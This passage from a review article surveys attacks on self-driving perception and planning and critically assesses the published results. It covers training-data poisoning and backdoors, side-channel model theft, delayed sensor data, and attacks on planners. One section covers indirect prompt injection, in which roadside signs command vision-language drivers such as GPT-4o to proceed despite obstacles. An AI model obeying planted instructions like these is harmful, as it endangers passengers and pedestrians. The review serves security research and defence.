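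Many of these attacks also avoid the problem of transfer between models. Domeke and colleagues didn't need a copy of any vision model, since no model can use a black frame. The attacker instead needs to know details of the camera, such as whether it has an infrared filter, how it merges exposures, or when it recalibrates. Data sheets give some of this information, and an attacker can buy a similar camera to practise on, which is usually easier than obtaining a carmaker's model.

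## What does access to the data, the model or the car's electronics add?

An attacker with only a printer or a lamp has to fool the vision model as the carmaker built it. Someone who can tamper with the training data can change what the model learns. Someone with access to the hardware may be able to copy the model, and someone with access to the car's internal network can alter or delay images before they reach the model.

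### Poisoned training data and backdoors

A vision model learns from labelled examples, so an attacker can teach it mistakes by adding false ones. Gupta and Passerone describe this attack, data poisoning, with a formula:

D' = D ∪ Δ, where |Δ| ≤ ε

D is the original training set, Δ is the set of examples the attacker injects, alters or mislabels, and D' is the set the model learns from. The budget ε here limits the number of examples in Δ, not the change to a pixel. The attacker tries to maximize the trained model's errors, on all inputs or on chosen ones, while keeping D' similar enough to D to pass the carmaker's data checks. Making a model worse on all inputs usually takes broad access to the data, but a few well-chosen examples can be enough to cause errors on one kind of input.

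A backdoor makes the error depend on a trigger, such as a particular mark or object:

f'(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary images x

f'(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen answer

Here f is a model trained on clean data, f' is the backdoored model, and T adds the trigger to an image. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found that backdoored models that learn to act by imitating recorded behaviour could perform almost as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared.

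Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, planted backdoors in four lane-detection models. The trigger was a small patch of brown mud, which they used an image generator to add to the road in 10% of the training images. In CULane, a dataset that includes complex city streets, that was about 8,800 of 88,000 images. In the false labels for these images, the lane lines were missing, shifted sideways or rotated.

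| Model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoning | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.01% | 74.20% | 76.41% |
| ADNet | 85.51% | 82.37% | 66.50% |
| SCNN | 69.75% | 68.75% | 70.74% |
| RESA | 78.98% | 77.39% | 73.39% |

After training on poisoned data, LaneATT lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. ADNet lost three points, which a developer might notice, but only by comparing it with a version trained on clean data. A developer who doesn't know the data is poisoned may not have that version.

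Liao and colleagues also placed real traffic cones of unusual shapes and colours on closed roads and took 100 photographs of them by day and night. The attack that shifts lane lines had a success rate of 57% on these images. The model didn't steer a car in this test.

The backdoor was hard to remove. Further training on clean data only lowered the shift attack's success rate on LaneATT from 74.19% to 63.68%. Deleting 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer lowered it to 15.87%, but also cut accuracy on clean images to 21.19%. Screening the data didn't help much either. A general-purpose vision-language model flagged only 3% of the images with mud and 6% of those with cones.

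### How much data or control the attacker needs

Ten per cent of a carmaker's training data would be a huge number of images, and the attackers in this experiment also had the original dataset and knew which model the victim would use. Some backdoors need less poisoned data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the success rate against a YOLO detector levelled off once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.9% of the data. Poisoning more data can also expose the attack by lowering the model's score on clean data. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a driving model that answers questions about camera images scored 72.30 on clean data when 5% of its training data was poisoned, and 69.12 when 20% was.

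Poisoned data alone doesn't work reliably against object detectors. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested an earlier poisoning method designed to hide any object that carries a trigger. It succeeded 28.65% of the time on one detector, 44.36% on another and 97.89% on a third. Their own method also changes the training procedure to penalise the model whenever it confidently recognises an object with the trigger. It succeeded at least 96.95% of the time on all three. This method requires the attacker to control the training, which is harder than poisoning data but plausible, because companies often outsource training, run it on rented cloud computers or start from someone else's pretrained model.

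A backdoor can also affect predictions of what will happen next. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, which predicts the next few seconds of video so that a separate planner can choose the car's path. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first frames but not the later ones, so the model learned that such riders vanish. In 86.2% of tests with the rider, the model predicted an empty road and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. Poisoning didn't worsen normal performance. Shuai and colleagues tested only one system and one trigger, and checked planned paths without letting the system drive.

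In their tests, a rider in blue also set off the same failure 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 31.4% of the time. This is a problem for the attacker, because a backdoor that reacts to ordinary road users could cause unplanned accidents that might lead the carmaker to discover it. A rarer trigger avoids this problem and can be easy to put in place. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes an attacker who prints the trigger and sticks it on the back of a parked car, without touching the victim's vehicle.

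### Stealing the model

A stolen model can supply the gradients that white-box methods need. A thief can steal the model by querying it or by measuring the hardware it runs on. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, which makes them a side channel, an unintended source of information. To find a weight (one of the model's parameters), the attacker records the signal while the model processes known images, calculates how the signal should vary for each guess at the weight's value, and keeps the guess that fits best.

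In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights in this way from two small Nvidia Jetson computers, which are used in robots and other devices that run models locally. They had to open the device and place a probe near the chip. Recording took ten days on one computer and one day on the other, and extracting each weight then took five or six minutes. At that rate, extracting a million weights would take about ten years, although many computers can share the work.

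In a more recent study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about copying a whole model. They point out that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layers. They simulated an ideal attacker with noise-free measurements and counted the recordings needed for a working approximate copy. An eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings and an eleven-layer one 20,000, but 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 backbone in the driving detectors discussed earlier, so this method probably can't yet copy a modern car's full model.

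But the attacker may not need a full copy. They can compute adversarial examples on an approximate one, and sometimes knowing the design may be enough, since the perturbations that Chen, Monteuuis and Petit computed transferred well between models with the same backbone. Learning the design is much easier than recovering the weights. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) cites an attack that identified a network's structure with a reported score of 99.75%, using only power readings available to software on the same computer. Vendors have since restricted access to those readings.

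Even with a perfect copy of a car's model, an attacker can't tell from the copy what the car is doing at the moment. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker has the weights of the victim's model but can't see the victim's live outputs or planned route, and so has to watch the car with a camera.

### Altering the model or its input

An attacker who can write to the model file can change the weights directly or replace the whole model with a backdoored one, without poisoning any data. Gupta and Passerone classify this as logic corruption, and list malicious updates and compromised fine-tuning among the ways to do it. To alter the model in a single car, the attacker has to get past the protections on the car's computer. If they control the carmaker's update system, they can send the altered model to every car that installs the update.

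An attacker can also leave the model alone and intercept the data between the camera and the computer. This makes the digital attacks described earlier more realistic, because someone who controls the connection can change every pixel of the image. Unless they only replay old data, they would still need the model or a good substitute, and enough computing power to alter each frame in time.

### Delayed sensor data

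Fusion software uses timestamps to match each camera image with a lidar scan from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack on this matching. The attacker disturbs the shared clock, forges timestamps, or sends an old scan with a new timestamp. The software then combines genuine images and scans from different moments.

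If a scan is δ seconds old, an object moving at speed v relative to the car appears about v × δ from its true position. The lidar in the KITTI driving dataset records about ten scans a second, so a delay of one frame makes a car with a relative speed of 50 km/h appear about 1.4 metres out of place.

Shahriar and colleagues delayed recorded data and measured the effect on three models that combine camera and lidar:

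| Model and task | Delay | No delay | Camera delayed | Lidar delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detecting cars (mAP) | 1 frame | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detecting cars (mAP) | 1 frame | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking cars (tracking accuracy) | 3 frames | 82.1 | 22.1 | 81.3 |

The lidar delay cut MVXNet's score by 88.5%, and the camera delay cut tracking accuracy by 73%. The detectors seem to get positions mainly from lidar, while the tracker uses the camera to recognise the same car from frame to frame. When both sensors lagged by one frame, BEVFusion's score fell to 9.6.

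Because mAP also counts misplaced boxes as errors, the 88.5% figure doesn't mean that the model missed 88.5% of cars. Many of the lost detections were probably cars that the model placed where they had been a moment before. This can still be dangerous, depending on the speed and the length of the delay.

Shahriar and colleagues tested forged timestamps on real networking equipment by connecting three Raspberry Pi computers through an automotive Ethernet switch. One sent stored camera images, one sent stored lidar scans, and the third matched the scans with the images. After six normal lidar messages, the attacker shifted the timestamps of the next eleven by five seconds, and the third computer paired scans with the wrong images. The test ran at one frame a second, much slower than a car's sensors, and did not involve controlling a vehicle.

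Shahriar and colleagues studied the effect on driving separately, using the open-source driving software Autoware on a simulated Tokyo street. The attacker impersonated the car's three lidars and sent old scans just before the genuine ones arrived. In one run, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. In a third, it lost track of its own position and hit the kerb. They describe these as examples and give no success rate. The only camera they list on the simulated car was for traffic lights, so the crashes seem to show the danger of old lidar data more than the danger of a mismatch between camera and lidar.

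The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the car and a way into its network, such as the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system, an insecure update or a compromised supplier. The simulated attack relied on messaging software that by default doesn't check who sends a message. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test the attack on a physical vehicle, where irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control.

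### Effort, reach and ordinary computer security

Starting one of these attacks is harder than sticking a patch on a sign, but some can affect far more cars. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Attack | Hardest step | Reach of one success | Main safeguard | Sign of the attack if the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Getting enough examples into the training set | Every car that receives the model | Access control, records of where data came from | Wrong output when the trigger appears |
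| Corrupted training or pretrained model | Controlling a supplier or training computer | Every car that receives the model | Access control, checks on suppliers | Wrong output when the trigger appears |
| Altered model file or update | Getting past the signature check | One car, or the whole fleet | Signed updates, checks when the computer starts | A file that differs from the released one |
| Model theft | Days of measurement, or very many queries | No car directly, but it helps attacks on all cars with that model | Encryption, shielding, limits on queries | None in how the car drives |
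| Interception or delay | Entering the car's network | Usually one car, or more if the same flaw works remotely | Authenticated messages and timestamps | Sensors that disagree, or old data |

Conventional computer security can deal with much of this. The carmaker signs an update by attaching a code that only it can produce, and the car rejects any update without a valid code. Signed timestamps and message counters would make old scans much harder to pass off as new. An attacker who has taken over the sensor's computer might still be able to sign false data, which is why Shahriar and colleagues recommend tying timestamps to hardware.

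A signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the model has learned. If the training set contained poisoned examples, the carmaker will sign the backdoored model itself, and every file check in the car will pass. The only evidence of the backdoor may then be the model's wrong answers when the trigger is in view. Once the carmaker knows about the backdoor, it can send a corrected model to the whole fleet. But it may first have to find the poisoned data and train again from the beginning, because when Liao and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on clean data, most of the backdoor remained.

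## Do end-to-end and language-model drivers open new attacks?

Most of the attacks described so far fool one part of a driving system, and the error must pass through the remaining parts before the car makes a mistake. Some newer systems replace these parts with an end-to-end driver, a single network that turns camera images into a path or into steering and speed commands. A vision-language driver adds a language model, which describes the scene and reasons about it in words before choosing an action.

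### What changes for the defender

When a car has separate modules, software can check their intermediate results. For example, if the detector reports a vehicle ahead, the software can check whether the lidar found something in the same place. The intermediate results inside an end-to-end network are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so there is much less to compare. A vision-language driver's written explanation is an unreliable check on its action, because the same model produces both and one attack can corrupt both.

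A sign detector relies on shape and colour, while a model with broad knowledge of streets might use context to recognise that a stop sign in an advert isn't meant for traffic. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes vision-language models as promising in unexpected situations, but calls their robustness to adversarial patches a major concern. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites a count of more than 20 designs. These differ a lot, so an attack that works on one may fail on another.

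Tesla has described its city-driving software as a single end-to-end network since 2024, but it is harder to tell how many other commercial cars use one. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) write in *Off the Rails* that commercial-grade systems already include generative planners, which produce or choose from many possible paths, and name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as examples. But MotionDiffuser predicts how other road users will move, and the Cosmos work they cite generates artificial training data, so neither example shows that such a planner is steering cars on public roads. The attack studies below used research models or general-purpose language models, not a carmaker's software.

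### Signs that give orders

A language model that reads the text in a scene may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the text where the model will find it instead of typing it in. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did this with signs in ordinary, readable words. Their attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but must know the vehicle developer's written instructions to the model and be able to send it images and see its answers.

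Holding up any sign isn't enough. In one example, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians although a sign told it to proceed. It gave the wrong answer when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. They therefore searched for words and colours together, looking for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ*]

Here Iᵢ is one of several images of the scene, g adds the sign to it, p is the developer's written instructions, f gives the model's answer, and yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the sum is the number of images on which the sign works.

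The search has two stages. First, another language model suggests short commands, and the researchers test each one in high-contrast colours on the images. The model uses the results to suggest better commands, and this stage ends with a list of ten. In the second stage, a program tries random combinations of command and colours, keeps the most successful, and draws the next batch from similar combinations.

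Burbano and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a much smaller open model, on three tasks. In the driving task, based on a system called DriveLM, the model answers questions about six camera images from recorded drives and then picks an action, such as braking. The other two tasks involve a drone, which chooses a roof for an emergency landing in one and looks for a police car in the other. The researchers also printed signs to attack a small robotic car. Another robotic car blocked its path, so the right answer was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows cover images that the search had not used.

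| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving tests with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. A model that is wrong this often without an attack shouldn't be driving. The attack was much more effective against GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

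The rates for the small car seem to count photographs from its camera, not drives that ended in a collision. The model's choices determined where a vehicle went in only one test, which used a simulated drone. The drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it.

In the small-car test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, and a command to proceed anyway because the sign suggested it was safe. A separate rule against driving into a detected obstacle would have blocked that command, but it wouldn't stop a sign from sending the car down a wrong road that is clear.

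An attacker may not need to run the whole search. In driving tests where the goal was always to make the car proceed, black-and-white signs with phrases from the list succeeded 66% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 84% for the full method. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in individual examples, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby can read.

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but don't test any. A filter could look for commands in the image or in the model's output. Developers could train the model to disregard planted text, or adapt methods that guarantee resistance to patches of limited size. They see little use in ignoring all text or obeying only authenticated sources, because a car on a public road sometimes has to follow a stranger's instructions, such as a road worker's handheld sign. They conclude that the model must judge whether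 an instruction is appropriate in the situation. This check would catch a command to drive into a crowd, but probably not a false diversion.

Both models are now well behind the leading ones. If GPT-4o was easier to command because it read better, newer models could be easier still, unless their judgement has improved more than their reading. More recent work studies models built for driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests Alpamayo, which reasons in words before it acts. It also cites attacks that freeze the actions of related models or alter images and text together.

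### Attacks on the chosen path

An attacker who has an end-to-end driver's parameters can also compute directly how each pixel affects the steering or the path. The attacker doesn't have to guess how the rest of the car will respond to a wrong bounding box.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, looked for one faint perturbation that would disturb both steering and speed in every frame of a driving clip. The work first appeared in a journal in 2024 and attacks models from 2019 to 2022, so it is mainly of historical interest. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

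a₁ × L(steering) + a₂ × L(acceleration)

Each loss shrinks as the model's output moves further in the direction the attacker wants. One goal may progress quickly while the other stalls, so the method keeps shifting weight to the goal that is behind.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated and seven real clips, with full knowledge of the models. In the simulated clips, the average steering error was 29.2° for one model and 25.6° for another, with speed errors of about 20 km/h. On the real clips, a third model's steering was off by only 3.5° and its speed by 11 km/h. With fixed equal weights, its speed error was 1.1 km/h. The third model also used images that record motion, which the researchers did not alter.

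Zhang and colleagues tested the models on recorded frames, not while driving. They compared the outputs for each frame with and without the perturbation, so it isn't clear whether a car would have recovered in the next few frames. They also tested each perturbation on the clip they had used to compute it, and found that the perturbations transferred poorly to another model.

The target in *Off the Rails* is a step that many recent planners share. These planners start with a fixed list of candidate paths, give each one a score based on the camera images, and choose the highest. The safe path's lead over a dangerous one is the margin:

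m = score(safe path) − score(dangerous path)

Suppose the safe path outscores a dangerous one by m, and an attack can move any score by at most c. The attack can lower the safe path's score and raise the dangerous one's, so a switch is possible only if 2c > m. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a switch, although Bouzidi and colleagues present this kind of condition as sufficient. Still, one of their planners chooses among 16,384 paths, and some of the dangerous ones are likely to score almost as well as the safe one.

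Their attack makes the planner drive forwards regardless of traffic, veer off the road, or brake abruptly. They had full access to four planners and tested them on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For each recorded scene, the planner chooses a path and a simulator checks whether following it would cause a collision. In the digital attack, they changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8/255. In a second attack, they pasted a patch onto the image of the nearest vehicle ahead, in scenes where that vehicle was 5 to 10 metres away. The table shows the share of scenes in which the car would have caused a collision.

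| Planner | All scenes: no attack | Digital attack | Scenes with a vehicle close ahead: no patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The digital attack requires access to the camera feed, but someone at the roadside could attempt the patch attack. The patch was far weaker and hardly affected the planner that the digital attack had disrupted most. Bouzidi and colleagues call these patches physical, but they never printed one, so real light and printing errors might weaken the attack further.

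The paper's success rates look more alarming than its collision rates because any drop in a scene's driving score counts as a success. By that measure, the digital attack succeeded every time, but the random patch also succeeded in 42% to 55% of scenes. The conclusion also gives a top collision rate of 60.4%, but in the detailed results that figure is the share of scenes where the car left the road.

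GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense estimate the collision risk of each candidate path. These estimates didn't prevent the attack, probably because they rely on the same corrupted internal features as the rest of the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety filter between the scoring step and the car's controls. The planners they attacked had no such filter, so the results may overstate the danger to a vehicle that checks its path against lidar or radar.

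### Taking the car somewhere else

An attacker can change where a car goes while it still drives safely. In *Beyond Crash*, an attacker driving ahead of the victim shows patterns on a screen on their car to lead the victim to a different destination, which could endanger a passenger or a cash delivery. The attacker computes patterns for five steering directions in advance and designs them to work even under the worst-case changes in the background and the victim's other inputs. On the road, the attacker's software uses a rear camera to track the victim's response and picks the pattern that best corrects the victim's course. The screen goes dark at red lights so that the victim stops as usual.

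The main tests ran in the CARLA simulator on routes from Bench2Drive, a set of driving scenarios. When the attacker had the victim model's parameters, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two models: SimLingo, a vision-language driver, and TCP, a much smaller network without a language model. The attack succeeded less often on routes with more junctions, falling from 25 of 26 attempts with one junction to 20 of 26 with three. Some failures were simulator crashes. On one route tested in 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in three because of heavy rain and low sun.

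The victims ran no red lights, although they broke the rules at two of five stop signs. An alarm that detects only dangerous driving might therefore miss the attack. A robotaxi company could remotely compare the car's position with its planned route, which should quickly reveal a wrong turn.

The researchers also tried the patterns on a small model car in two indoor settings, using a phone as the screen on the car ahead. The model car should have gone straight. In the first setting, its steering averaged 20.5° to the left with the left pattern and 13.1° to the right with the right one, compared with 1.4° to the right without a pattern. This shows that a real camera can pick up the patterns well enough to affect steering. The test had no route to change, no traffic and no junction, so it doesn't show that the attack could redirect a full-size car.

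To simulate an attacker who doesn't have the victim's parameters, the researchers computed patterns on one version of TCP and tested them on two others. One version completed the attacker's route in all four trials, and the other completed at least 79% of it. These versions are closely related, so the test is more like attacking a car after a software update than attacking an unknown model.

### Easier to mislead, or differently vulnerable?

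These studies don't run the same attack on a modular car and an end-to-end car under equal conditions, so we can't tell from them whether either design is safer overall. Their comparisons between newer models are more informative. SimLingo's language model gave it no advantage over TCP against patterns on a screen. In Burbano and colleagues' drone-landing task, the vision-language model LLaVA resisted ordinary computed patches fairly well. An attacker with full access to the model succeeded 10% of the time with a patch covering 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time with one covering 64%. The researchers think step-by-step reasoning helped LLaVA resist. But they didn't attack LLaVA with signs, so the success rates of patches and signs aren't directly comparable.

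Computed patterns still depend on the attacker knowing the model. Bouzidi and colleagues found that perturbations barely transferred between different families of planner. Even among the three GTRS planners, which share a backbone, a transferred perturbation lowered the driving score by no more than about 10%. A shared backbone helped the attacker far more in the detector tests by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, perhaps because that attack allowed larger changes and computed them separately for each image.

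For attackers using patterns, the newer designs mainly change what a successful attack can achieve, since the attacker can target the car's path or destination directly. The case that vision-language drivers are easier to mislead is strongest for written commands. A conventional sign reader recognises a fixed set of signs and can't obey a sentence, but GPT-4o often obeyed sentences written in plain black and white. Burbano and colleagues tested their signs on new images but not on new models, so an attacker may still have to practise on the model the car uses.

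Defenders also have to look for different evidence. *AD²* proposes a detector for end-to-end systems, but a detector that searches for unnatural patterns has little to detect in a neatly printed sign. The wording is more likely to reveal the attack, either to software that can assess the instruction or to a passer-by who reads it.

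## Do these attacks make real cars fail?

Most of the success rates given so far count the frames in which a vision model gave a wrong answer. They don't show what the car would have done, because a car that misses a stop sign in six frames out of ten may still stop at the line every time. Finding out requires running the rest of the driving system too, in a simulator or on a vehicle. Shen, Wang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022 in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a title it shares with the 2026 survey mentioned earlier) and found that only 25.4% of the work they examined had tested the effect on a whole vehicle. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied kind, the figure was 7.4%. All the studies of attacks on drones in the review included such tests, perhaps because a drone costs far less than the $250,000 that the review gives for a self-driving test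 car.

### Why a wrong frame often changes nothing

A tracker usually drops an object only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames, such as 6 in Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo or 40 in one research tracker. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independent of the other frames, its chance of hiding the sign in 6 particular frames in a row is 53% (0.9⁶). For 40 frames, it is 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). The 2022 *SoK* cites an estimate that even 98% success per frame may not be enough to affect tracking.

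Even if the tracker loses the object, a stored map or another sensor may contradict the camera.

In the 2026 *SoK*, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against any sensor in cars, ground robots or drones. They traced how each kind of error would have to spread through the vehicle's systems to cause harm. Three properties of the error matter most: its precision (how closely the attacker controls it), its continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and its closeness to the victim's vehicle. A false obstacle far down the road may disappear before the car has to react. But errors close to the car are harder to cause with light or lasers, because a nearby object fills more of the image and gives the detector more detail.

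Whether an attack makes a car fail also depends on the design of the driving software. Researchers have misled neural networks that predict where other vehicles will go, but Apollo uses its vulnerable predictor only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that fools the predictor in isolation might therefore have no effect on an ordinary marked road.

A small error early in the system can also cause larger ones later. In a trial on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track. That track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system no longer predicted where the vehicle would go. Zhang and colleagues changed the labels directly in the data, so the trial doesn't show that a sticker could have the same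 effect.

### Stop signs in a simulator

In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a complete driving system run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them as an approaching car would see them at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found them. They then drove a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and randomly deleted stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

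The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but in the main test the car never drove past it without stopping. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. The detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign in time.

The results for one of the detectors, YOLOv2, also show how a frame count can exaggerate an attack:

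| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The study counts every frame in which YOLOv2 misses the stop sign as a success for the attack, which gives an average success rate of 71.2% over nine distance ranges. By the same measure, the rate for an ordinary stop sign is 66.4%, because YOLOv2 couldn't detect distant signs even without the pattern. The pattern made a difference only within ten metres, when the car should already have been braking.

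Wang and colleagues then used full knowledge of the detectors to redesign the attacks for the distances at which missing the sign matters. On YOLOv5, this raised the share of missed frames only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but the share of runs in which the car ran the sign at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. Across all the cases they compared, the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points. A moderate increase in missed frames can therefore make an apparently harmless attack dangerous if it comes at the distances that matter.

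Even the original attacks sometimes caused failures. With other settings for the tracker and brakes, one of them made the car fail to stop at the sign in 18% of runs on average. A T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in about 47% of runs in its original form, and in 82% after it was redesigned.

The simulation may also understate the danger of hiding attacks. A tracker drops an object after a long run of misses. The simulation deletes detections at random, which spreads the misses out, but a real pattern that works at a certain distance and angle probably works for many frames in a row.

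### The test on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether these attacks work on commercial cars, in a study presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4, without revealing which results belong to which model. C1 could read stop signs, C3 and C4 could read speed-limit signs, and C2 could read both.

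They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) by Jia, Lu and colleagues. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They computed each pattern on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Five sign-reading functions, three attacks and two substitutes gave 30 combinations.

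The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it. The researchers drove each combination three times. All the cars showed the unaltered signs every time.

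| Attack | Transfer success in its own paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Each combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign reader, though C2 read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. The attack with by far the highest published transfer rate was the only one that never worked, even though its designers reported success against an unnamed commercial car. A high transfer rate between research models evidently did not predict which attack would work on these cars.

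The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things, so the drop between them looks larger than it is. The original papers mostly averaged over frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only four cars, each from a different brand.

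### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory for much longer than a tracker would. To check, they parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited up to a minute, then drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 had kept the sign in memory every time, and C1 never had. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes.

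Memory of this kind makes signs harder to hide. Suppose a car gets 10 independent looks at a sign, and an attack fools each look with a probability of 0.9. A hiding attack has to fool every look, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

It therefore succeeds only about 35% of the time. An appearing attack has to fool only one look, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or practically 100%. Even with only a 0.2 chance of fooling each look, it would succeed 89% of the time. A false stop sign that flashes briefly on a billboard could stay in such a car's memory until the car has passed it.

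Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach into n distance ranges and write fᵢ for the share of frames fooled in range i:

hiding = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

k = d / (n × v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The exponent k is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each range. They applied the formulas to the same attacks on research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second.

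| Attack | Frames fooled | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| The same three, hiding, transferred | 39.1% on average | 12.6% on average |

Transferred attacks score higher here than two of the white-box attacks because the score is a product across distance ranges, so a low success rate in one range can greatly reduce it. For example, the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues fooled the model they were designed to attack in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, but fooled the other models in 32.0% on average.

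The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* fooled the model in about three times as many frames as the paper's appearing attack. But over the whole approach, the appearing attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's. When the attacks were transferred, the appearing attack reached 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

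But memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance. C2 was the only car the attacks fooled, even though it remembered signs, and every attack failed on C1, which didn't. The patterns may have transferred poorly to the models in the other cars.

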